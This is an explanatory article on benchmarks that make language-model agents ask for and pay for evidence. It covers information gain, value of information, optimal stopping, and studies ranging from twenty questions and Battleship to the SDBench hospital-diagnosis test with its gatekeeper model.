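# Testing language-model agents that must ask and pay for their evidence

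## Two ways to test a model: with the evidence given, or with the evidence to be asked for

Developers compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on standard problem sets called benchmarks. Most benchmarks use one-shot question answering, in which the model gets all its information in a single prompt and answers once. In interactive evaluation, the model acts over several turns, and what it learns depends on what it does. In some interactive tests, the examiner withholds relevant facts, releases them only when the model asks, and either charges for each request or caps the total number of requests.

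Many problems can take either form. For example, an exam question about a car that will not start would include everything a mechanic found out. The battery is three weeks old and reads 11.6 volts, well below the 12.6 or so of a full one. Nothing drains it while the car is parked. After a jump start, with the engine running, the voltage is 12.1, where a working charging system would hold it near 14. The model is asked which part has failed. The answer is the alternator, which should recharge the battery as the car drives, and a model that knows a little about cars can work that out from the 12.1-volt reading alone.

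In the other version, the model is told only that the car will not start. It has 50 dollars and may ask the owner a question for 1 dollar, read the battery voltage for 5, jump-start the car and measure again with the engine running for 15, or test overnight for a drain for 40. If it pays only for the battery reading, sees 11.6 volts and answers that the battery is worn out, it is wrong with 45 dollars unspent. If it starts with the overnight test, it finds nothing, and after the battery reading it has 5 dollars left, too little for the running measurement that would identify the fault. A better run asks how old the battery is, reads the voltage, and then takes the running measurement because a flat battery only three weeks old needs explaining. This run identifies the alternator as the fault after spending 21 dollars.

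The model in the one-line version is an agent, a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives their results and decides when to finish. The prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent are its scaffold. The battery's age and the three test results are hidden evidence, which the agent receives only if it asks for it. Each question or measurement is a request. The responder holds the hidden evidence and replies to requests; it may be a program, a database or another model. The 50 dollars are the budget, which other tests set in turns, measurements or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The full exam question is the one-shot counterpart of the one-line version because it gives all the obtainable evidence at the start.

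The car and the right answer are the same in both cases, but whoever wrote the exam question had already decided that the running voltage was worth measuring and included the reading.

### The loop and its notation

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, write the process down in a way that fits most tests of this kind. At turn $t$ the agent has a history

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

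which is every observation $o$ and every action $a$ so far, in order. The first observation is the opening complaint. From the history the agent chooses its next action $a_t$, either a request or a final answer. A request has a known cost $c(a_t)$, zero or more, and brings a reply $o_{t+1}$, which joins the history. The loop ends when the agent answers or the budget $B$ runs out. The agent's task is to make a correct final answer as likely as possible while keeping

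$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t) \le B,$$

where $T$ is the last turn. In the better run on the car the costs are 1, 5 and 15, the answer is free, and the sum of 21 is well inside $B = 50$. Under this rule savings earn nothing: a run that spent 49 dollars on the way to the same answer would do just as well.

Mathematicians call such a problem a partially observable decision process. The decision-maker acts step by step without seeing the true state of the situation, which it knows only through observations. Each action must therefore depend on the history so far, or on the probabilities of the possible states given that history. For the car, the state is the failed part, and requests for evidence don't change it, since measuring a voltage doesn't repair anything. Only the agent's knowledge and remaining budget change from turn to turn.

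Tests differ in details that affect what a score means. In *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the agent answers questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by named relations. When it has used up its calls, it gets a notice and one last turn in which it may only answer, so the scorer can distinguish an agent that ran out of calls from one that never produced an answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes tests that give the agent its total budget at the start and the remainder after every turn. Without this information, an agent might exceed its budget merely because it lost count. In the logic puzzles of Yue and colleagues, a wrong answer uses up one of 20 rounds, but the agent may continue. Answering is therefore also a way to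 request evidence, because the agent learns something from being told "incorrect".

### What the agent must do besides reason

Both versions of the car problem require knowledge of cars and reasoning from voltages to a fault. The exam question supplies the evidence, but in the one-line version the model must also decide what evidence to seek. Yue and colleagues argue that most reasoning benchmarks under-measure this ability because they give the model little room to use it.

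Asking for evidence begins with noticing that something is missing, and roughly how much. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with some facts removed and asked how many they would need to settle the question. On logic problems where the right number was two, the models guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

Next the agent needs rival hypotheses, because a request is useful only if they predict different replies to it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which the hidden animal can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills either identifies the shark or rules it out. Asking whether it has a backbone would waste a turn, since all four do. A model answering an exam question also weighs hypotheses, but the deciding fact is already supplied, so the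 model doesn't have to think of looking for it.

An agent also has to change course when a reply counts against the line of inquiry it has been following. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tests this outside medicine and car repair. The agent searches a tree whose branches have hidden values. Some branches look good early on but lead to nothing better, so an agent that settles on one never finds the best ones. *Failing to Explore* proves that splitting a fixed budget among several parallel searches cannot beat the best possible single search. Splitting the budget still helped language models, so their single searches were far from the best possible, but this result alone does not show whether that was because they failed to abandon bad branches.

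Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. In the run where it blamed the battery after one reading, it showed premature closure, which means settling on an answer before obtaining the evidence that could overturn it. Huang and colleagues found that models often stopped before they had enough information to determine the answer. The opposite mistake is ordering tests that can no longer change the answer, which wastes money in a hospital or a garage even though it does no harm in an exam.

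### Chat and tool use

A multi-turn test does not necessarily require a model to ask for evidence. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) compares its own benchmark with other multi-turn benchmarks, including MT-Bench, which grades a model's conversation on about 80 questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. MT-Bench holds back no facts for the model to discover. An experiment by Laban and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues contrast with their own, comes closer. Laban's group split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns, and models did worse than when they received the full instructions at once. But the model receives the pieces whether or not it asks for them, so it gains nothing by asking good questions.

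Tool use differs in another way. An agent that searches files or calls programs makes requests, often many, but the test may not set a common price on them. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents working on personal computers, runs each system under limits suited to that system. Some agents have caps on tool calls and clock time, while ChatGPT's agent mode has whatever limits the hosted product sets. This is a sensible way to find out what each product can do, but a weaker measure of how well an agent chooses its requests, because one system may have been free to make more of them.

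Forbidding the agent to ask questions is a quick way to check whether a test withholds evidence the agent needs. Yue and colleagues did this with 46 situation puzzles, short and seemingly absurd stories whose explanation the player must recover through yes-or-no questions. Six models released in 2025 all scored 0% from the story alone. With 20 rounds of questions, the best of them solved 30.4% of the puzzles and the worst 4.3%. The models therefore had to ask questions to solve any of these puzzles, but they still failed on most of them.

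### Origins

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1960s, a program by Warner and colleagues diagnosed congenital heart disease from probabilities, but only after someone had collected all the relevant findings. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described a program at MIT that could start from a single complaint, such as a persistent cough. The program named a test for the doctor to perform, used the result to update its probabilities, and gave a diagnosis once no remaining test was worth its price. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the method to physicians in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

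Gorry's trials already had most of the parts of a modern test. One routine simulated the patient by drawing a disease at random and answering the program's requests according to the stored probabilities, which makes it an early responder. Gorry also ran twelve real cases of bone tumour, with nine possible tumour types and 32 available tests, and compared each diagnosis with the one the program reached when it had all the findings, which was effectively a one-shot counterpart. He concluded that asking in sequence could substantially reduce the number of tests. By his own account, the costs he used, 1 unit for a test and 100,000 for a wrong diagnosis, were arbitrary. At that ratio, the program should have skipped only tests it estimated had almost no chance of changing the outcome. The program also had a great advantage over a language model because its users supplied every probability and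 cost in advance.

*Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) describes how medical schools tested people the same way in the 1960s. They used patient management problems, paper exercises that gave a student the initial complaint and scored every action after that. Experts disagreed about the best route through a case. A student's scores on different cases were also only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 to 0.2, so examiners could learn almost nothing about general skill from a few cases. Examiners then developed shorter written scenarios, which were more efficient but mainly tested the final decision. Examiners thus adopted the one-shot medical question, which many language-model benchmarks borrow, partly because interactive tests were hard to score.

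The parlour game of twenty questions, which dates from at least the eighteenth century, poses the same problem, except that every question counts equally against the player. In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied a version in which one of the answers may be a lie. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on the game in 2023, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions. A win within five turns scored 1, each further turn took off 0.02, and a player that had not won after 20 turns lost. GPT-4, the best player, identified 31% of everyday things and 50% of celebrities. Volunteers who checked GPT-3.5's replies found about 3% of them wrong.

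Medical versions followed in 2024. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into simulated consultations in which the agent has to talk to a patient and gather data. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) made similar questions interactive and found that models never asked for more information unless the prompt offered them the option.

### The claim at issue

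In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published hospital cases into a test with priced examinations. They warn that the older, static benchmarks "risk overstating model competence". Taken literally, this means that a model scores higher when it is given the evidence than it would if it had to obtain the evidence itself. Consistent with this, Schmidgall and colleagues report that accuracy in the simulated clinic fell, in the worst cases, to below a tenth of what it had been on the original questions.

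A broader claim is that one-shot scores mismeasure what an agent can do, whether they are too high or too low. They may rank models in the wrong order or miss some faults. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) lists inefficient gathering and a poor choice of tests among the failures that static questions do not capture. One-shot scores may also be too low. Yue and colleagues let models check intermediate steps on 52 hard mathematics problems with a judge that had the solution, and found that repeated independent attempts using about the same number of tokens underestimated the models. However, the independent attempts had no help from the judge, so the two scores do not measure quite the same thing.

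Testing either version requires running the same model on the same cases in both forms. Even then, the interactive score may be lower because the agent asked badly, because the responder withheld something it should have given, or because the budget was too small for anyone to succeed.

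## What a request is worth, and when to stop asking

To judge a request as bad, an examiner needs some idea of what a better one would have been worth. Two measures can help. Expected information gain is how much a request should reduce uncertainty on average, in bits. The value of information is how much learning something before deciding should improve the decision on average, and the agent can compare this improvement with the cost of learning it. The two measures often favour the same request, but a request can also reduce uncertainty without improving the agent's answer.

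### Bits and decisions

Suppose an agent gives each possible cause $\theta$ of a fault a probability $p(\theta)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities,

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely causes have 2 bits. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took this quantity from Claude Shannon's work and used it to compare experiments. For a request $a$ that may bring any of several replies $o$, the expected information gain is

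$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H[p(\theta \mid o)]\big],$$

the entropy before the request minus the average entropy after the reply.

Suppose a machine has broken down for one of four equally likely reasons, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. A 100-dollar test shows whether the cause is among the first two or the last two. Either result leaves two equally likely causes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the test yields 1 bit of information. A 20-dollar test confirms or excludes one particular cause. A quarter of the time it confirms the cause, leaving no uncertainty. Otherwise three equally likely causes remain, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so this test yields 0.81 bits. The 20-dollar test therefore yields about four times as much information per dollar, 0.041 bits against 0.010.

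A mechanic who buys the cheap tests one at a time will spend 45 dollars on average to find the cause, and never more than 60, because the third test identifies it whatever the result. Two expensive tests also always identify the cause, but they cost 200 dollars. If the budget were instead a cap of two requests at any price, the expensive tests would be better, because two cheap tests leave two candidates half the time, and guessing between them gives an overall accuracy of 75%. Asking narrow questions may therefore be sensible when the budget limits spending but wasteful when it limits the number of requests.

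Lindley developed the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent in a priced test does have to reach a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the classic treatment of what information is worth to someone in that position. If $U(d,\theta)$ is the payoff from decision $d$ when the truth is $\theta$, then

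$$\mathrm{VOI}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d,\theta)\mid o]\Big] - \max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d,\theta)].$$

The first term is the average payoff from making the best decision after seeing the reply. The second is the payoff from the best decision without the reply. Considered alone, a request is worth making if the difference exceeds its cost.

Suppose a correct diagnosis of the broken machine is worth $R$ dollars, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the mechanic can buy at most one test. Without a test, the mechanic guesses correctly a quarter of the time. The expensive test leaves two candidates, so a guess is then right half the time. The cheap test identifies the fault in one case out of four and otherwise leaves three candidates, so the mechanic is again right half the time overall. Both tests are therefore worth $R/4$, and the expensive one's extra 0.19 bits add no value.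 The cheap test pays for itself when a correct diagnosis is worth more than 80 dollars, and the expensive one only when it is worth more than 400.

A request can provide information and still have no value. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the alternator has failed. A test has an 80% chance of raising this to 98% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 58%. The expected gain is 0.16 bits, but the agent will name the alternator after either result, so the test doesn't make its answer more likely to be right.

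That isn't quite enough reason for the agent to stop. If it can run the test again, with independent errors, a second bad result would lower the alternator's probability to 17%, and the agent should then change its answer. Running the test twice raises the agent's accuracy from 90% to about 96%. An agent that values each request only by its effect on an immediate answer would never request the first test. This is premature closure, even though the agent's arithmetic is correct at each step.

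### Searching at a cost

The stopping rule determines when the agent stops asking and answers. Finding the best rule is an optimal stopping problem, which usually requires valuing whole sequences of requests and soon becomes unmanageable. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a family of problems in which the agent can avoid this. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with a known fee to open and an unknown reward drawn from a known probability distribution. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, and keeps only the best reward she finds.

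Weitzman gave each box a reservation price. Leaving out delays and interest, the price $z_i$ of box $i$ solves

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - z_i,\,0)\big],$$

where $c_i$ is the fee and $x_i$ the reward. It is the reward in hand at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping and opening this one more box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, and to stop as soon as the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

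The box with the highest average reward may not be the best one to open first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because success with omega would end the search and after a failure the firm can still develop alpha. When every success brings the same reward, the rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest probability of success per dollar next.

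Most tests of language models fall outside the family. Weitzman required the boxes to be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. In diagnosis, a single reading can change the probability of every fault, which is often the reason for taking it. He also noted that the rule can give the wrong order when Pandora may open only some of the boxes, as under a cap on requests. For example, if the firm may develop only one project, it should choose alpha, even though the rule doesn't rank alpha first.

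Agents in these tests can usually also name a cause they have not checked, which is like taking one of Pandora's boxes without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that this option can change both the order of search and the point at which to stop. In one of her examples, a student has offers from two schools and can learn what each is worth by visiting it, at a cost of 0.25 per visit. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. The student should visit A first if a visit is required before enrolling, but should start with B if it is not, because if B is worth nothing, the student can choose A without paying for a second visit, since A is always worth at least 1. With more schools, the best order can depend on what the student learned on the first visit, and in general no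 simple ranking of the schools gives that order.

### Three boxes worked backwards

Small cases can still be solved by backward induction, which works back from the last possible decision to the first. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version of the boxes problem suited to a language model. Exactly one box holds a prize worth 1. At each turn the agent either checks a box or guesses which box holds the prize, and a guess ends the game. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1, so a correct guess after two checks earns $g^2$.

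Let the prize be in box A with probability 0.5, in B with 0.3 and in C with 0.2, and let $g = 0.8$. Suppose the agent has checked A and found it empty. B now has probability 0.6 and C has 0.4. Guessing B is worth 0.6. Checking B is worth 0.8, because the agent will know where the prize is whatever it finds, and pays one discount for knowing. It should check. Now go back to the start. Guessing A is worth 0.5. If the agent checks A, half the time it finds the prize, and half the time it lands in the two-box position that is worth 0.8. The value of checking is

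$$0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.72,$$

so it should check A first.

With $g = 0.55$, a check in the two-box position is worth 0.55 and a guess is worth 0.6, so the agent should guess. At the start, checking A is worth $0.55 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.44$, less than the 0.50 from guessing immediately. The best policy is therefore to name box A without checking, although this will be wrong half the time.

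Ding and colleagues also state a short rule: guess if the most likely box has a probability greater than $g$, and otherwise check it. At $g = 0.55$ this gives the wrong move, because 0.5 is less than 0.55 and the agent would check. Their full algorithm, which they prove optimal in an appendix, gives the right one. It calculates

$$V(S) = \max\big\{\,q,\;\; g\,\big(q + (1-q)\,V(S')\big)\big\},$$

where $S$ is the set of boxes still in play, $q$ is the probability of the likeliest one, and $S'$ is the set without it. The value of a single remaining box is 1. Since $V(S')$ can never exceed 1, checking can never be worth more than $g$. A top probability above $g$ is therefore enough to justify a guess, but a guess may be right below it too. The short rule treats a check as if it always led to the prize for one discount, which holds with two boxes and fails with three, where a failed check may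 leave the agent guessing or paying again. In this example the two disagree whenever $g$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.62. The slip does not affect the experiments, because Ding and colleagues compared their models with the full algorithm.

### Whether the model reasons badly or misjudges what it knows

An agent can choose wrongly in the boxes game because it fails to weigh known probabilities against the cost, or because the probabilities it uses are wrong. To separate these causes, Ding and colleagues supplied the probabilities in some runs and withheld them in others, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, on 100 three-box games with varying discounts.

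| Condition | Games played as the best policy would | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities withheld, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
| Probabilities withheld, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities supplied, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities supplied, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

Even this small model could do the calculation when it had the numbers and was allowed to reason, but the numbers did not help it when reasoning was off. In one game the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the reward to a fifth of its previous value. The agent should have guessed the second box at once, for an expected reward of 0.68. With reasoning off, the model checked the least likely box, then the most likely, and guessed the third when a correct answer was worth only 0.04.

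The low scores without probabilities are limited evidence of poor reasoning. The policy used for scoring depends on those probabilities, so even a perfect reasoner who treated the boxes as equally likely would often have departed from it. The game shows that the model can reason about costs, but it can't show whether a model can judge its own uncertainty, because the uncertainty is about the boxes and the experimenters know the odds.

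The second task comes closer. The model had to answer 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set heavy in obscure facts, and could first retrieve one relevant text at the price of a discount $g$ drawn between 0.1 and 0.65. If $p_{\text{da}}$ is the probability that it answers correctly from memory and $p_{\text{ret}}$ the probability after retrieval, it should retrieve when

$$g \cdot p_{\text{ret}} \ge p_{\text{da}}.$$

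A model that always retrieved was right 57.8% of the time. At $g = 0.6$, a retrieval is worth about $0.6 \times 0.578 \approx 0.35$, so the model should retrieve unless it has at least a 35% chance of being right without retrieving. At $g = 0.2$, that threshold is 12%.

The rule needs a value for $p_{\text{da}}$, and the model's own estimates were very inaccurate. Ding and colleagues had the model state its confidence and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, which was 0.618. The model answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so most of this gap must be overconfidence. The researchers then fitted a curve on separate questions to convert stated confidence into observed accuracy, and the error fell to 0.029. A low error does not mean that confidence is higher on the questions the model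 gets right, because stating 22.6% confidence every time would also have produced an error close to zero.

The corrected estimates helped only modestly. With reasoning off, the model retrieved for 97.7% of questions, whatever the price, and earned an average reward of 0.244. With reasoning on, it retrieved for 61.4% and earned 0.283. When the prompt also contained the corrected estimate, it retrieved for 65.3%, earned 0.293, and responded much more to the price. Given the average accuracies, a rule that ignored the question and used only the price would earn about 0.26. With reasoning on, the model beat that even without the corrected estimate, so it must have had some sense of which questions it could answer. Ding and colleagues say it answered when it came up with a plausible candidate and retrieved otherwise. A model that does this can rank questions fairly well by how likely it is to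 answer them correctly, even when its percentages are wildly off. It needs accurate percentages only when it has to compare them with a price.

In the third task, the model wrote code to answer a question about a data file whose format it could not see. It had to get three details right: the character that separates columns, the quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. It could pay for a test that revealed one detail, or pay to run its code and see what happened. The file's name gave hints about the format, which a separate small predictor, trained on past files, turned into probabilities. The predictor picked the right format detail 67% of the time, about as well as the names allow.

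Supplying these probabilities raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240, and from 0.259 to 0.268 when Ding and colleagues also trained the model on the task by reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour changed more. Without the probabilities, it always ran a test before trying any code, even after training and even when running code had a low cost. With them, it sometimes tried the code first, and did so less often as the cost of running code rose. The trained model with probabilities had a statistically clear advantage over the one without when a code run cost the same as a test or less. The advantage disappeared when a code run cost two or four times as much as a test, since testing first was a good policy there anyway. Uniform probabilities lowered the reward to 0.251, and misleading ones at 95% confidence lowered it further, to 0.203.

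On this evidence, when a model is allowed to reason about a short problem, the weak point is getting usable probabilities. But only the question-answering task tests what a model knows about itself, and the gain there was 0.010. The file task tests knowledge of the world that the model could in principle have learned in training. None of the three tasks requires a long chain of requests in which each reply changes the value of all the other requests, and Ding and colleagues warn that harder settings may require stronger reasoning.

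### Making models choose questions by information gain

Other researchers leave less to the model's judgement. They have it propose several questions, calculate the expected information gain of each in ordinary code, and send the best one. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this for twenty questions. At each turn the model lists candidates for the hidden thing, the program discards any that contradict earlier replies, and the model proposes questions that might divide those left. The program then scores every question with an equivalent form of Lindley's measure,

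$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(o \mid \theta)]\big].$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain if the agent knew the answer to the game. A question is good when the agent can't predict the reply but could if it knew that answer.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the second term with a game about a famous man born in the twentieth century. For "Is this person European?" the two terms are 0.97 and 0.17 bits, so the gain is 0.80 bits. For whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal, the first term is almost as high, at 0.89 bits, but the second is 0.88 because even someone who knew exactly who he was would still be guessing. The gain is only 0.01 bits. Several earlier systems used only the first term and would have rated the two questions nearly equal.

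Six models played with 100 hidden targets in each of three categories. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a good question. The success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 45% to 86% on celebrities and from 34% to 64% on everyday things. Much of the gain came from the calculation itself. When GPT-4o had to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions without the calculation, it reached only 50% on celebrities. The filter on hypotheses mattered as much. Without it, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, because models kept listing candidates that earlier replies had ruled out, and did so more often as the game went on.

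Good questions are of little use to a player who can't act on the answers. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) separates asking from acting in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A captain looks for hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board with the help of a partner who can see them. Each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks the partner a yes-or-no question, up to a total of 40 shots and 15 questions. The study assumes that the partner's answers are wrong 10% of the time, so a question can yield at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

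GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, asked many questions that could not have told them anything new (14.6% and 18.5% of their questions, respectively). Choosing questions by information gain cut this to about 1% or less and raised the best average information gain to 94% of the maximum. But it raised their targeting scores by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Llama's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 only when a program also used the replies to work out where a ship was most likely to be, and decided when to ask and when to fire. With this help, Llama beat GPT-5, a much stronger model playing without help, in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost.

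The program that chose between asking and firing looked one step ahead. It asked a question if the expected chance of a hit after the reply, multiplied by 0.95, exceeded the chance of a hit now. Without look-ahead, Llama tended to use all its questions early, whereas human players and GPT-5 asked about eight per game and kept some for later. With look-ahead, Llama spread its questions out too. GPT-5 did not gain significantly from having its questions or shots chosen for it, which suggests that it was already doing something equivalent.

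*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the measure for medicine by counting related diseases as partly the same. A question that separates two kinds of pneumonia then scores lower than one that separates pneumonia from a heart attack. This brings the measure somewhat closer to the value of information, since related diseases often call for similar treatment. Wong and colleagues took 469 published cases, hid the findings, and had a language model play the patient. Their system's diagnostic accuracy was 26.9 percentage points higher than that of a model that answered from the masked description without asking questions.

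Most of that 26.9-point gain came from being able to ask. A model that made up its own follow-up questions, with no calculation, trailed the full system by only 5.7 points and asked 9.81 questions per case, against the full system's 8.96. Wong and colleagues describe the gain as a 48% cut in errors in one passage and a 32.3% cut in another; the second fits their accuracy figures. Measuring a gathering loss would require comparing the asking agent with a model that had all the findings. The 26.9 points don't measure that loss, because the one-answer model never saw the hidden findings. The simulated patient gave clear answers to every question, which real patients do not, and Wong and colleagues say this may overstate the system's performance.

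Here too, a stronger model gained less. On the MEDIQ cases, choosing questions by calculation added 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9 for Llama 3.3, but 2.3 for GPT-5.1. Even when the calculation no longer helps a model choose questions, it can still be useful for judging the questions the model chose.

### When the hypotheses cannot be listed

All these calculations need a set of hypotheses and a probability for each reply under each of them. According to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), such an explicit model of the world distinguishes this way of choosing experiments from rules of thumb. In Battleship, the rules provide a model, so a program can generate any number of legal boards and discard those that conflict with the replies so far. Gorry's 1967 diagnostic program had a model because its users typed in every probability.

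In twenty questions, the agent cannot list every hypothesis, because the hidden thing could be anything the model can name. Choudhury and colleagues work from a sample of hypotheses, and found that a model left to itself puts far too much confidence in a few of them. They also tested a case in which the hypotheses have no natural boundaries. The agent had five multiple-choice questions to find out a person's taste in films, and each hypothesis was a paragraph describing a possible viewer. No one can list all such paragraphs or say how probable each one is. But the agent can estimate how each sampled viewer would answer a question with a few fixed options, so Choudhury and colleagues measured uncertainty over the answers instead of the viewers. This improved the film recommendations, but the resulting figure is only how much the agent can expect to learn about the sampled viewers, who may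 not include anyone like the real one.

The same gap can make the calculated value wrong for the request that matters most. Suppose the agent diagnosing the car that would not start lists a worn battery, a drain while parked and a faulty starter, but not the alternator. Under all three, the voltage with the engine running should be near 14 volts. Because the reply looks certain in advance, the calculated information gain and value of information are both zero. The agent will therefore never pay 15 dollars for the one measurement that would have shown its list to be incomplete. MedClarify partly remedies this by adding one exploratory question to the candidates at every turn, aimed at conditions the model has not yet considered. But it then ranks that question against the others by expected information gain, which it calculates from the diagnoses already on the list.

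## A complete example: diagnosing hospital cases by ordering tests

In a hard hospital case, too, nobody can list every hypothesis in advance. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI built a priced test from 304 such cases, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The cases appeared between 2017 and 2025 in a *New England Journal of Medicine* series on clinicopathological conferences, where a doctor reasons through a puzzling case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Each report is several pages long. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

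Earlier studies gave models condensed versions of cases from this series, with the findings included, and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. In SDBench the agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One opening describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, cloudy areas on his chest images and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The agent may then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests, or give a single diagnosis, which ends the case.

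### The gatekeeper and the bill

The responder is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which Nori and colleagues call the gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. When the agent makes a specific request, the gatekeeper gives only what a doctor could learn from that question or test. It refuses to interpret results or give hints. It also refuses vague requests, so the agent must order a blood count, for example, rather than "blood work". If a finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the gatekeeper gives it only when the agent orders the exact test that reveals it.

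Any number of consecutive questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so an agent that asks questions, orders a test and then asks more questions pays for two visits. A language model translates each test order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the system looks up their prices in a 2023 table from a large US health system. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a model estimated the prices of the rest. In the standard set-up, the agent has no spending limit and is scored separately on its accuracy and its average bill.

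### One case from opening to diagnosis

Nori and colleagues include a transcript of a case that they ran on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, so the model could not have seen the answer in training. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and with thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in her chest and around her heart and blood vessels. The agent was MAI-DxO, the team's scaffold around a language model.

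MAI-DxO began with three rounds of five questions. The woman had been breathless for two months and was also unusually thirsty. When the agent asked about earlier scans, the gatekeeper described two CT scans and an MRI, which showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. The agent paid nothing extra for these findings because the question was part of the $300 visit. That is fair when a patient has already had the scans, but it means an agent can save a lot of money if, before ordering anything, it asks what other doctors have done.

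The agent now had three candidate diagnoses. One was IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition that forms fibrous masses in several organs. The others were lymphoma and Erdheim-Chester disease, in which immune cells called histiocytes invade the bones and other tissues. The agent ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4, along with routine blood tests. The IgG4 level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86, so the agent moved IgG4-related disease from first to third on its list and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. It then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in a gene called BRAF. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease. Before accepting the diagnosis, the scaffold prompted the agent to state whether it was sure and whether any further test could rule the disease out. The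 agent repeated its diagnosis, which was correct.

The published transcript marks which replies came from the journal's report and which ones the gatekeeper made up, but the agent did not see these marks. The gatekeeper made up 12 of the 21 replies, including the biopsy, the X-rays and the normal IgG4 level that changed the order of the list, but the mutation came from the report.

### Why the gatekeeper invents findings

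In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case had no result for a request. This happened often, with both physicians and models, and it caused two problems. A journal report mostly contains the tests the treating doctors thought worth doing, so an agent can infer from "Not Available" that it has departed from their approach. The reply also penalises an agent for following a sensible plan of its own, because it gets no evidence. Nori and colleagues therefore changed the gatekeeper to make up a result consistent with the rest of the case, without any sign that the result is invented.

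A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented. They looked for leaked diagnoses, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight (1.6%) and, after discussion, agreed that none of them had revealed the diagnosis.

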